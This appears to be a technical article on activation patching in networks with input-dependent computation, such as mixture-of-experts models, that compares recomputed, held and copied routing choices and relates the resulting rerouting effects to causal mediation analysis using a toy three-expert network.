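# Causal interventions on neural networks whose computation graph depends on the input

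## Activation patching and networks that choose their own computations

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input and stores one of the intermediate values it computes, called an activation. The researcher then runs the network on a second input, replacing the corresponding activation with the stored one. If the output moves towards the output for the first input, the stored activation carried something that helps cause the difference between the two outputs. The method is used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network by the algorithm its parts carry out. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) call it a central experimental tool of that field and list its uses, from locating stored facts in language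 models to automating the search for the components behind a skill.

In many current networks, the input affects which parts run or when computation stops, and a value copied in by activation patching can change either. Standard accounts of the method assume that a network performs the same operations on every input.

### Causal models and interventions

A computation graph shows the operations a network carries out and the values that pass between them, with an arrow from one value to another when the second depends on the first. Patching experiments treat this graph as a causal graph, so a researcher can ask what the output would have been if one value had been different.

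*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and one mechanism per variable. A mechanism, also called a structural equation, is a function that returns the variable's value given the values of the others. The mechanisms determine the arrows between variables. Y is a parent of X if, for at least one setting of all the other variables, changing Y alone changes what X's mechanism returns. A solution is an assignment of values that satisfies every mechanism. When the arrows form no cycles, there is exactly one solution, and for a neural network, running the network finds it.

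A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Suppose X holds a digit, normally 0, and Y is true when X is greater than 5. Fixing X to 7 makes Y true, because Y's mechanism still computes its value from X, but fixing Y to "true" leaves X at 0.

An interchange intervention is a hard intervention whose constant comes from another run of the same model. Take a model M, a base input b, a source input s and a variable A. Solve M with input s and read off the value of A, written A(s). Then fix A to that value and solve M with input b. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, write the resulting output compactly as

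M(b | A ← A(s)).

The run on b is the base run, the run on s is the source run, and A is the site. Terms vary a lot between papers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls the base run the destination, and many papers refer to clean and corrupted runs, either of which can be the source. Here, "activation patching" and "interchange intervention" mean the same operation.

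*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the use of this operation with a network that receives three numbers and returns their sum. Suppose we suspect that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the subtotal at some internal location, and then adds the third. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the network returns 6. To test the suspicion, we run it on this input again but replace the value at that location with the value from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the suspicion is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would mean that the copied value made no difference, and 15 would suggest that the location already held the full sum. Causal abstraction, the theory from which these definitions come, is about matching a network to a simpler causal model in this way.

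### One patch in an ordinary transformer

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. In a dense transformer every layer runs in full for every token. Variengien and Winsor write out the equations for the GPT-2 design. At layer l and token position k the model keeps a vector z(l, k), known as the residual stream, and each layer adds two terms to it:

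z(l, k) = z(l−1, k) + a(l, k) + m(l, k).

The term a(l, k) comes from attention, which gathers information from position k and all earlier positions in the layer below. The term m(l, k) comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time and takes z(l−1, k) + a(l, k) as its input. The model computes its logits, one score for each possible next token, from the last vector at the last position.

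The usual example is factual recall. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Here the first is the source prompt and the second is the base prompt. The researcher runs the source prompt and stores, for example, the MLP output of layer 10 at the last token of the landmark's name. The researcher then runs the base prompt unedited for comparison, and runs it again with the stored vector replacing the corresponding layer 10 output. All later layers recompute their values from a mixture of the two prompts.

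To measure the result, Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". They scale the change so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it moved the output all the way to that of the source run:

effect = (LD patched − LD base) / (LD source − LD base).

For example, if the difference is +4 in the source run, −4 in the base run and +2 after the patch, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. One reason to prefer this measure to the probability of "Paris" is that the probability may not reveal components that push against the right answer. Researchers repeat the procedure for every layer or attention head to find the sites with large effects.

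The measured effect of patching a site depends on which run is the base. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a component that works only if two earlier components, A and B, both carry the right information. Copying A from a good run into a bad one does nothing, since B is still wrong, but copying A from a bad run into a good one breaks the behaviour. A site's effect may also depend on what other sites are doing, and patching one site at a time generally cannot show whether it does. Kadu and colleagues prove that, for an idealised linear connection between two sites, single-site patches miss 30% of the dimensions in a broad class of candidate explanations (all cubic polynomials in the two sites' values). With five sites the share is 71.4%. The problem may be smaller in practice. On one well-studied connection in GPT-2 small, Kadu and colleagues changed the upstream attention head and found that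 the downstream head's effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run.

These difficulties concern what we can conclude from a patch, but in a dense transformer the patch itself is well defined. The site exists in the source run, so there is a value to copy, and in the base run, so there is a place to put it. After the site, the patched run performs the same operations as the unedited base run, in the same order, on different numbers. The equation for z(l, k) holds for any text. Only the number of positions varies, and Zhang and Nanda handle that by using replacement prompts with the same number of tokens. People working on dense transformers have little reason to state these conditions, because the architecture guarantees them.

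### Four ways to lose the fixed graph

*Dynamic Neural Networks* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2021) surveys networks that adapt their structure or parameters to the input. The networks relevant here make choices, which are discrete decisions about what runs next. Together, the choices in a run determine its path, the set of operations that ran.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the single MLP of a dense transformer layer with many small networks called experts. A router scores each expert using the current token's vector. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, using weights that depend on the scores. Two prompts can therefore use different experts at the same layer and position. If the source run used expert 17 and the base run did not, a researcher can store expert 17's output, but the base run has no corresponding output to overwrite.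 A patch in an earlier layer, at a site both runs share, can still change the scores of every router in later layers.

Networks with adaptive depth run a different number of layers for different inputs. Some use early exit, where a rule checks after certain layers whether the answer is good enough, often by the model's confidence, and ends the computation if it is. Others skip individual layers. In Han and colleagues' formulation, a gate multiplies the layer's contribution by 0 or 1 before it is added to the running vector, and a layer with gate 0 does not run. In either case, the source run may not have run the layer of interest. With early exit, the patch may also raise the model's confidence and end a run that would otherwise have continued for another ten layers.

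Other networks apply one block of layers repeatedly, with the same weights each time, and determine during the run how many repetitions an input needs. One older method uses an accumulated halting score to determine when to stop. Transformers of this kind are called looped transformers. The name of a site in these networks has to include the loop number, but if the source run stopped after four loops and the base run took seven, the base run's sixth loop has no obvious counterpart in the source run.

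Diffusion models produce their output by refining it over many steps. A masked diffusion language model starts from a row of blanks. At each step the network predicts a token for every blank, and a sampling rule then fixes some of them, for instance the most confident predictions. The fixed tokens become part of the input to the next step. Each pass through the network may be entirely dense, so the choices sit between the passes, in the order in which positions get their tokens. A patch at step 3 can lead the sampler to fix a different word at step 4, and everything after that starts from a different text. (An ordinary language model that writes a whole sentence also feeds its own choices back in. The Eiffel Tower experiment avoids this by reading the scores for a single next token.)

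### Why attention is a different case

The ordinary transformer does not have this problem, because its computation graph stays fixed even though its attention weights vary with the input. The softmax function in standard attention gives every position in view a weight above zero. If a patch lowers the last token's attention to the word "Colosseum" from 0.6 to 0.1, the network performs the same multiplications and additions with different numbers, and the output changes smoothly. Han and colleagues therefore group soft attention with methods that adapt parameters or features, not with those that change the architecture. They make the same distinction within mixture-of-experts networks. A "soft" mixture runs all its experts and only reweights them, so its graph stays fixed, whereas a "hard" mixture does not run an expert whose weight is zero.

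With hard selection, a tiny change in two router scores can swap the eighth-ranked expert for the ninth, so a different function acts on the token. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, point out that an answer's score can jump at such a swap even while the router scores change smoothly. Which experts run seems to matter far more than how the layer weights them. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports a preliminary test on Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B in which giving the eight selected experts equal weights raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 34.4%, while selecting the experts at random raised it by 2,436%.

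One can draw the network as a fixed graph that includes every expert, with switches that turn most of them off. But the switches still depend on the patched value, so a patch can still change which experts are on.

### How common the problem is

Hard selection is standard in the open models that interpretability researchers now study. Alibaba's Qwen team lists 40 layers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each with its own 256 experts. Each layer runs eight of these, selected for each token, plus one shared expert that runs for every token. Google DeepMind lists 30 layers for Gemma 4 26B-A4B, with 8 of 128 experts active, plus one shared expert. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026), a study that steers such models by switching experts on and off, includes two more models with hard selection.

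| Model | Layers | Experts to select from, per layer | Selected per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 40 | 256 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 30 | 128 | 8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 36 | 128 | 4 |

For each token, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B selects 8 of 256 experts 40 times, and each selection has about 410 trillion possible outcomes. Routers are far from random, so similar prompts will share many experts, but an experimenter cannot assume that two runs used all the same ones. Gemma 4 has one mixture-of-experts size and four dense sizes, including the largest, so a researcher can encounter both situations within one model family.

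Suppose someone patches layer 10 of the mixture-of-experts Gemma and the logit difference moves 0.75 of the way from "Rome" to "Paris". The copied vector may have carried the identity of the landmark, which the later layers used just as they would have used the original. It may also have changed the router scores in layer 14, so that an expert that was idle in the base run supplied part of the answer. If the patch changed what ran afterwards, it is unclear what the 0.75 measures. The experimenter could let the later routers recompute their selections or force them to repeat earlier ones, and the two procedures can give different numbers for what looks like the same patch.

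## Drawing every possible path as one causal graph

The usual way to recover a fixed graph is to include every operation that could run and add choice variables that switch parts of the graph on and off. Each router decision then becomes an ordinary variable with its own mechanism, and the list of variables is the same for every input. The graph is large but manageable, with 10,240 selectable experts for one token in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Drawing each path separately would be impossible because the model has more than 10^584 possible paths.

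The graph does not specify what value an expert has in a run that did not use it. How that value is defined affects which patches make sense and what they do.

### A toy network with three experts

Take a network with two input numbers, h and u. A router adds them and picks one of three experts: A if the sum is below 1, B if it is at least 1 but below 2, and C if it is 2 or more. The experts receive only h. The output is the chosen expert's value plus u. Written as a gated graph, the network has these equations:

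r = h + u

c = A if r < 1; B if 1 ≤ r < 2; C if r ≥ 2

eA = 2h, eB = 8 − 2h, eC = 4h

gA = 1 if c = A, otherwise 0 (and likewise for gB and gC)

y = gA·eA + gB·eB + gC·eC + u

One can think of h as the activation a researcher wants to patch and u as everything else that influences the router. With h = 0.5 and u = 0, the sum is 0.5, expert A runs, and the output is 1. If u rises to 1, the sum becomes 1.5, expert B runs and returns 7, and the output is 8. Of that increase of 7, only 1 comes from u itself, and the other 6 come from the change of expert. (For simplicity, the toy network runs one expert at a time and does not weight its output.)

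All three experts have an arrow to the output y, because each can change y when the router selects it. The arrows therefore stay the same for every input, although in any one run two of the experts have no effect on y.

### Gates

In *Gates*, Minka and Winn introduced a notation for graphs whose parts switch on and off. They start from factor graphs, which represent a probability distribution as a product of factors, each a function of a few variables. A gate is a box around some of these factors. It is on when its selector variable has one particular value, called the key, and off otherwise.

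Mathematically, a gate raises its factors to the power 1 when it is on and to the power 0 when it is off. Anything to the power 0 is 1, so the factors in an off gate drop out of the product. In the toy network, write m for the value the chosen expert returns. Then

p(m | h, c) = fA(m, h)^gA × fB(m, h)^gB × fC(m, h)^gC

where fA puts all its probability on m = 2h, fB on m = 8 − 2h and fC on m = 4h. When c = A, only fA remains.

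*Causality with Gates* (Winn, 2012) uses the same device for interventions. An intervention on a variable Z gets its own switch, doZ. When doZ is false, a gate connects Z to its usual parents. When doZ is true, that gate is off and another sets Z to the value the experimenter wants. A patch and a router's choice are then both switches that determine which mechanism applies.

To reason about such graphs, Winn extends d-separation, the standard test for whether two variables are independent given some observed ones. The two variables are independent if every connection between them in the graph is closed. An observed variable closes any connection that runs through it, except one that joins two of its parents. A connection that joins two parents through their shared child is open only if the child or one of its descendants is observed. Winn adds the rule that a connection through an off gate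 is closed.

In the toy network, suppose h and u vary independently across inputs. If a researcher collects only the inputs that went to expert A, h and u are no longer independent, because their sum must be below 1. An input with h = 0.9, for example, must have u below 0.1. If the researcher instead forces the choice to A on every input, the gate connecting c to the router's sum is off, and h and u stay independent. Sorting runs by the expert they used can therefore give different results from forcing the expert.

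Judea Pearl's do-calculus has three rules for simplifying probabilities that involve interventions. Winn derives all three from the extended test. Below, X and Z are variables one can set, Y is the outcome, W is any other observations, and "doX" means that the switch for X is true.

- Dropping an observation: P(y | doX, z, w) = P(y | doX, w) if Y is independent of Z given doX and W.
- Treating an intervention as an observation: P(y | doX, doZ, z, w) = P(y | doX, z, w) if Y is independent of the switch doZ given doX, Z and W.
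- Dropping an intervention: P(y | doX, doZ, w) = P(y | doX, w) if Y is independent of the switch doZ given doX and W.

Pearl's version of the rules deletes arrows from the graph before testing for independence. In Winn's version, switched-off gates disable the arrows instead. People who experiment on neural networks rarely need the rules to estimate an effect, since they can run the intervention. But the derivation means that adding switches to a causal graph requires no new causal theory.

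Winn, however, allows only factors inside gates, not variables. The toy network satisfies this restriction if each expert is a single function and m sits outside the gates. But even a small real expert has hidden activations. An activation inside expert B exists only on paths that use B, so its variable belongs inside B's gate, where Winn's treatment does not apply. Minka and Winn allow variables inside gates but do not provide a version of d-separation or do-calculus for them. Researchers can move the variables outside the gates only by giving them a value on every path.

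### What value does an unselected expert have?

The three plausible answers are the value the expert would have returned if it had run, zero, and no value. The table compares what these answers imply for expert B in the run with h = 0.5 and u = 0, which uses expert A.

| Value of an unselected expert | B's value in this run | Copying that value into a run that uses B | Setting B's value to 7 in this run |
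|---|---|---|---|
| What it would have returned | 7 | B contributes 7 | Output stays at 1 |
| Zero | 0 | B contributes nothing | Output rises from 1 to 8 |
| No value | None | Output has no value | Undefined unless the choice changes too |

The toy equations above use the first answer, since eB = 8 − 2h whichever expert the router picks. Every site then has a value in every run, so the ordinary definition of an interchange intervention works without exceptions. One drawback is the extra computation, since running all 256 selectable experts in a Qwen layer instead of eight takes 32 times as much work for those experts. A more serious problem is that the 7 had no part in producing the output. An expert is also normally trained only on the tokens its router sends it, so its output for other tokens may mean very little. A researcher who copies such a value learns what the expert can do with an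 input, which may have nothing to do with what the model did.

Minka and Winn discuss such a drawing, in which every branch produces a value and an extra factor picks one. They prefer gates because the two drawings give different results under approximate inference. That objection does not apply to a neural network, because its forward pass is exact.

A numerical variable inside one of their gates defaults to zero. In an example from genetics, a selector determines whether a genetic variant affects a trait such as height, and the variant contributes 0 when the gate is off. This default suits a mixture-of-experts layer well because an unselected expert adds nothing to the layer's sum, and it requires no computation. But it makes an expert that did not run look the same as one that ran and returned zero. For example, with h = 4 and u = −2.5, the toy router picks B, and B returns exactly 0.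 The choice of which variable defaults to zero also matters, because B would return 8 if its input were set to zero.

The last column of the table shows that the original equations and the zero-default equations, which agree on every unpatched run, disagree once someone patches an unselected expert. With zero as the default, the switch is part of the expert's own mechanism: eB equals 8 − 2h if c = B and 0 otherwise, and the output is eA + eB + eC + u. A hard intervention replaces the whole mechanism, including the switch, so setting eB to 7 adds 7 to the output even though the router never chose B. In the original equations the switch comes after eB, so the same intervention has no effect on the output. Anyone reporting a patch to an unselected expert therefore needs to say where the switch is.

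The third answer is the most accurate record of what happened. Geiger and colleagues use it in a causal model of bubble sort, an algorithm that sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbours. The model has room for lists of any length, and a special symbol marks each variable that a given run does not use. Every later mechanism must then have a rule for handling the symbol. For example, if the toy network's source run used A and its base run used B, copying eB from source to base gives the output mechanism the symbol instead of a number.

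### Models with variables that are sometimes absent

Other fields had this problem long before mixture-of-experts models became common. *Probabilistic Reasoning with Undefined Properties in Ontologically-Based Belief Networks* (Kuo, Buchman and colleagues, 2013) considers properties that apply only to some things, such as level of education, which people have and rocks do not. In its example, the probability that something could have caused a certain kind of damage is 0.1 for a non-animal, 0.3 for a non-human animal, 0.5 for a human with low education, and 0.9 for a human with high education.

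One method adds "undefined" to the possible values of each property. A full table for the example then needs 27 rows, although only four cases can occur. The other method leaves "undefined" out and uses a property only where it applies. Kuo and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same answers and find that the second is faster. In the second method, the order of a statement's parts matters. "Expert B ran, and it returned 7" is false in a run that used A, because the first half is false and the second need not be evaluated. If the order is reversed, the statement has no truth value, because "Expert B returned 7" is meaningless in that run. Programmers rely on the same rule when they check that x is not zero before dividing by it.

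Interventions need a similar rule. *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (Peters and Halpern, 2021) defines a very general type of causal model that comes with a list of allowed interventions. For each input and each allowed intervention, the model directly gives the set of possible outcomes. The only requirement is that, in every outcome, the variables set by the intervention have the values it gave them. *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables* (Halpern and Peters, 2021) gives a logic for these models that cannot express statements about interventions outside the list.

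The list of allowed interventions is the same for every input, so it cannot include "set eB to 7, but only if B runs". It can include "set c to B and eB to 7", which makes sense on any input, while leaving out setting eB by itself. This seems a good way to handle a site that exists on only one path. The general framework has serious drawbacks, though. Peters and Halpern point out that their models do not correspond to directed acyclic graphs, so the do-calculus and other graphical tools do not apply. For a neural network, a table listing the output for each patch would qualify as such a model, but it would explain very little.

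Contingent Bayesian networks label each arrow in the graph with the condition under which it is active (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005, *Approximate Inference for Infinite Contingent Bayesian Networks*). Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues (2012), in *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages*, give the example of an unknown aircraft on a radar screen. If the aircraft is a helicopter, it has a rotor length, which affects whether the radar shows a characteristic flash. If it is a plane, the flash has a fixed probability, and the arrow from rotor length to the flash is inactive.

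A description of one case in such a network can be partial, as long as it includes everything needed to work out the variables it mentions. For the toy run with h = 0.5 and u = 0, the values of h, u, r, c, eA and y are enough without eB. If someone changes c to B, those values are no longer enough, because y now depends on eB.

Arora and colleagues show how a standard sampling algorithm goes wrong at this point. To switch from a plane to a helicopter, the algorithm first fills in a rotor length. The only rotor length a plane can have is "null", and a helicopter has "null" with probability zero, so the algorithm cannot move between the two cases properly. They solve this by removing the variables that depend on the aircraft's type, changing the type, and then sampling new values under the new type. Similarly, if a patch changes the path, an experimenter has to compute the newly needed values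 on the new path and cannot take them from a run where they did not exist.

Chain event graphs start from a tree of events instead of a list of variables. *The causal manipulation of chain event graphs* (Riccomagno and Smith, 2007) uses an example in which the police suspect someone of throwing a brick through a window and stealing money. If they have to release the suspect, nobody collects forensic evidence and no witness testifies, so the variables for evidence and testimony do not exist in that case. The tree omits the branch, as *Constructing a Chain Event Graph from a Staged Tree* (2020) explains. A chain event graph makes the tree more compact by merging equivalent positions.

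This approach makes it easy to define an intervention at one point on one path. Riccomagno and Smith consider, for example, what would happen if the witness had to identify the suspect in cases where the glass on the suspect's clothes matched the window. They also prove an analogue of Pearl's back-door theorem, which gives conditions for working out a causal effect from observations. For the toy network, the tree has three branches after the router, and eB appears on only one of them. For the Qwen model, the tree has more than 10^584 branches, and merging them can help only where different selections lead to the same later behaviour. The method therefore looks practical for only a few choices at a time, rather than a whole model.

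### Unrolling a loop

A looped network needs a separate variable for each loop. Suppose a block adds an update f(z) to the state z, and an exit rule determines after each loop whether to continue. Unrolled, the network becomes

z(t+1) = z(t) + s(t) · f(z(t)), for t = 0, 1, …, T − 1

where s(t) is 1 while the network is still looping and 0 from the exit onwards. The output depends on z(T). After the exit every update is multiplied by zero, so z(T) equals the state at the exit. This is the "zero" answer again, applied to loops that did not run.

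T is the maximum number of loops, and without it the list of equations would never end. T must be large enough for patched runs as well as ordinary ones. Suppose the base run stops after loop 7, but a patch at loop 3 would make it continue to loop 12. If the experimenter chose T = 10, the graph stops the patched run two loops early and gives the wrong output. Many networks have a built-in loop limit, which is the natural choice for T.

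One could avoid T by drawing a single state with an arrow back to itself. But an equation such as z = z + f(z) describes only a state that no longer changes and omits the steps that led to it. Geiger and colleagues merge all the passes through the list in their bubble sort model this way, and get a cyclic model whose stable states are sorted lists. This model can describe the result of sorting, but it can't be used to patch loop 3 because it no longer contains loop 3.

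The alternative is to accept infinitely many variables, but then the equations can have more than one solution even without a cycle. Peters and Halpern give the example X1 = X2, X2 = X3, and so on forever, where each variable is 0 or 1. This has two solutions, all 0 or all 1, because each variable depends on the next and the chain never reaches a starting point. If every chain of dependencies reaches a starting point, there is exactly one solution. The states of a looped network meet this condition because each depends on the one before, back to z(0).

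The output is harder to draw, because if a run could stop after any number of loops, the output might depend on any of the states. In the structural models of Ibeling and Icard's *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (2019), every variable has a whole number as its time and may depend only on variables with earlier times. No whole number is later than the times of all the states, so the output can't be given a time. *First-Order Context-Specific Likelihood Weighting in Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2022) has a related condition for a language of probabilistic programs with conditional rules. A program may define infinitely many variables, but each may depend on only finitely many others, and there can be no cycles. A single output for an unlimited loop breaks this condition too. Geiger and colleagues avoid the problem in their model of bubble sort by giving every pass its own row of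 variables. The answer is the contents of the first row that the next pass leaves unchanged.

Ibeling and Icard also treat a program itself as a causal model. The program writes each variable once. An intervention fixes some variables, prevents the program from overwriting them, and lets the rest of the code run, which is close to what patching software does. They prove that programs of this kind can express the same causal claims as their (computable) structural equations, under three conditions:

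- The variables have a time order that fits how they influence each other.
- Fixing a variable at the value it already had changes nothing. Experimenters can test patching software for this by copying an activation from a run into the same run.
- Every variable gets a value under every intervention that a computer could carry out. A program that skips expert B therefore has to write "undefined" for B's output. A network that a patch could send into an endless loop does not qualify, because its output would never get a value.

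The experimenter has to choose which variables to fix, because neither the program nor the gated graph determines this. If a patch fixes only h in the toy network, the router adds the new h to u and may pick another expert. To keep the old expert, the experimenter also has to intervene on c.

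## Three definitions of a patch: recomputed, held and copied choices

An experimenter can intervene in three ways: fix the site alone and let the network recompute its later choices, fix the site and hold those choices at their values from the base run, or fix the site and copy those choices from the source run.

### The definitions on the gated graph

Let A be the site, and let C stand for all the choices that come after it. For a patch at layer 10 of a mixture-of-experts model, C contains the selections of every router that the patched value can reach. The patch cannot affect choices before the site, so those stay as they were in the base run. With b as the base input and s as the source input, the three outputs are:

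- Recomputed choices: M(b | A ← A(s))
- Held choices: M(b | A ← A(s), C ← C(b))
- Copied choices: M(b | A ← A(s), C ← C(s))

In all three definitions, the experimenter sets the site to its source value. With recomputed choices, each later router then selects experts based on the input it receives. With held choices, the experimenter forces the later routers to repeat their selections from the base run. With copied choices, the experimenter forces them to repeat their selections from the source run. The network computes everything else after the site as usual, including the outputs of the selected experts.

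Each of these is an ordinary interchange intervention. Geiger and colleagues' definition allows several source inputs that supply values for non-overlapping sets of variables. For held choices, s supplies the site's value and b supplies the choices. Copying a value from a run into the same run normally changes nothing, but here it prevents the patch from changing C. For copied choices, s supplies both the site's value and the choices.

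*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) treats an intervention as a query to a model. In those terms, the three procedures are different queries to the same gated graph, so their answers can differ without contradicting each other.

The three definitions often give the same output. In a dense transformer, C is empty and all three reduce to the usual patch. Recomputed and held choices agree if the patch leaves every later choice unchanged, and held and copied choices agree if the base and source runs made the same choices. If the source input is the base input, all three must return the unedited output. *RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) uses such self-patches as a check in its experiments on mixture-of-experts models.

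### The three patches in the toy network

The toy network uses the sum of h and u to select expert A, B or C, applies that expert to h, and adds u to the result. On the base input, h = 0 and u = 0, so A runs and the output is 0. On the source input, h = 1.5 and u = 1. The sum is 2.5, so C runs and returns 6, and the output is 7. The patch site is h.

The table gives the output for every combination of h and expert, with u at its base value of 0.

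| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 0 (base run) | 8 | 0 |
| h = 1.5 | 3 (held choices) | 5 (recomputed choices) | 6 (copied choices) |

With recomputed choices, the router adds the new h to the old u, gets 1.5 and selects B, which neither the base run nor the source run used. On a scale where 0 is the base output and 1 is the source output, the patch has an effect of 0.71 with recomputed choices, 0.43 with held choices and 0.86 with copied choices. Before scaling, the output with copied choices falls short of the source output by 1, which is the amount u adds in the source run.

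The output with recomputed choices can fall outside the range of the other two. Suppose the source input has h = 1 and u = 1 instead, which selects C and gives 5. Patching h into the same base run now gives 2 with held choices, 4 with copied choices and 6 with recomputed choices. The recomputed output exceeds the source run's output because the patch switches the run to an expert that happens to return a large number.

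The 5 is what this network would output if the experimenter changed only h. The 3 is what the new h produces through the parts that the base run used. The 6 measures how much of the source run's behaviour the site and the path reproduce together.

An experimenter could also copy only the choices and leave the site alone. Du and colleagues do something similar by copying a run's router scores into another run at every routed layer. In the toy network, forcing C while h stays at 0 has no effect, because A and C both return 0 there. But when h is 1.5, switching from A to C raises the output from 3 to 6. An experimenter who copied only the choice would therefore wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter which of the two experts runs.

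### The rerouting effect depends on the order

The total effect of the patch with recomputed choices is 5. Subtracting the effect with held choices leaves the part that appears only when later choices may change. This is the rerouting effect:

rerouting effect = M(b | A ← A(s)) − M(b | A ← A(s), C ← C(b)) = 5 − 3 = 2.

It seems natural to conclude that the content of h accounts for 3 and the change of expert for 2. But this split changes h first and the expert second. One can also change the expert first:

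- Content first: the output goes from 0 to 3 and then to 5, so content adds 3 and the switch to B adds 2.
- Choice first: the output goes from 0 to 8 and then to 5, so the switch to B adds 8 and content subtracts 3.

Both splits add up to 5, and both use only outputs that the network produces when h and c are set to those values. But they give opposite signs for the effect of the new content, because A doubles h while B subtracts twice h from 8. Raising h from 0 to 1.5 changes the output by +3 through A, −3 through B and +6 through C, so the content of h has no effect that is independent of the expert that reads it.

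So "routing accounts for 40% of this effect" means little without a convention for the order, since the other order gives 160%. Xu and colleagues are also cautious about percentages in their own experiments, where they run the same edit with later expert sets free and then held. Changing the routing rule also changes the effect under study, so they do not treat the difference in prediction error between the two conditions as the percentage of the effect that routing mediates.

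### Direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis deals with the same difficulty in medicine and the social sciences. It tries to separate the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, from the rest. In the toy network, the cause is the change in h and the mediator is the choice of expert.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines the natural direct effect as the change in the outcome when the cause changes but the mediator keeps the value it had before. In our example, this is the effect with held choices, which is 3. The natural indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the cause stays the same but the mediator takes the value it would have had after the change. This is the 8 in the choice-first split. The two effects sum to 11, although the total effect is 5.

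Pearl proves that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. In the toy network, the reverse change starts from the patched run and returns h from 1.5 to 0 with B held. This raises the output from 5 to 8, an effect of 3. Subtracting 3 from the indirect effect of 8 gives the total effect of 5. In a linear model, reversing a change reverses the sign of its effect, so the direct and indirect effects add to the total. The sign does not reverse in the toy network, where raising h with A held adds 3 and lowering it with B held also adds 3.

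The term "natural indirect effect" is defined in different ways in this literature. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines it with the treatment already switched on, so that it and the direct effect sum to the total effect. In the toy network, it is 2 by that definition and 8 by Pearl's. Robins and Greenland's older terms, which *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains, are clearer. Their "pure direct effect" is the effect of 3 with held choices, and their "total indirect effect" is the rerouting effect of 2.

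Work on neural networks has not settled on one convention either. Geiger and colleagues define the direct and indirect effects by comparison with the fully changed run. In the toy network, this gives a direct effect of 5 − 8 = −3 and an indirect effect of 5 − 3 = 2, which sum to −1. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures a component's direct effect and subtracts it from the total effect to get the indirect effect. The two always sum to the total, but only because the indirect effect includes everything not measured as direct.

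What is left over has a name and a formula. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, explain that the two valid splits differ by a "mediated interaction", and that choosing between them means assigning this quantity to one side or the other. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the formula for a single individual. Write y(h, c) for the output when the content is h and the expert is c. Then

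mediated interaction = y(1.5, B) − y(0, B) − y(1.5, A) + y(0, A) = 5 − 8 − 3 + 0 = −6.

An experimenter can avoid choosing an order by reporting the interaction separately. The effects are then 3 from content alone, 8 from the switch alone and −6 from their interaction. This needs only one more run, with h left at 0 and the choice forced to B.

The interaction can even be the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates proteins and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though taking the drug treats the disease. A mixture-of-experts model could behave similarly if a patched vector carried information that only an idle expert could use and also caused the router to select that expert. A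 patch with held choices would then show no effect.

The number of valid splits grows quickly with the number of mediators. Daniel and colleagues count 24 for two mediators when one can affect the other, and find that going through them all is impractical for three. A patch at layer 10 of a 40-layer mixture-of-experts model is followed by about 30 routers. Treating all their selections as the single variable C keeps the number of splits at two, but doesn't separate the routers' individual contributions.

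Daniel and colleagues also consider averaging over the splits, which gives 0 for content and 5 for the switch in the toy network. The average does not depend on the order, but the 0 for content hides that changing h moves the output by 3 in either split.

### Copying a choice from a patched run

The choice-first split needs a value that neither original run contains. Expert B ran only after the patch, so an experimenter cannot copy that choice from the plain base run or the plain source run. The solution is to run the patched network, record that its router selects B, and then run the base input again with h unpatched and the choice fixed at B:

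M(b | C ← C(b | A ← A(s))) = 8.

Geiger and colleagues call this a recursive interchange intervention, because the value it copies comes from a run that already contained an interchange intervention. They use the same construction to describe path patching, a method for sending a change along selected connections in a network. In path patching, the experimenter changes a sender, lets the change reach certain receivers, and can freeze other components at their base values. Here h is the sender and the choice of expert is the receiver. Holding choices is also a kind of freezing, but of selections instead of activations.

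Researchers who study people can rarely do anything like this. Pearl, following Robins and Greenland, points out that measuring the natural direct effect would require testing the same patients both with and without treatment. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart, 2019) gives the example of a college preparation course that improves students' readiness partly by raising their self-awareness. Isolating that part would require comparing the course with a version that left self-awareness unchanged, and no such version exists. An experimenter can run a neural network on the same input as often as needed and force any choice, so the strong assumptions that epidemiologists need to estimate these effects are unnecessary. The experimenter still has to decide which effect to compute.

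### What else a definition has to fix

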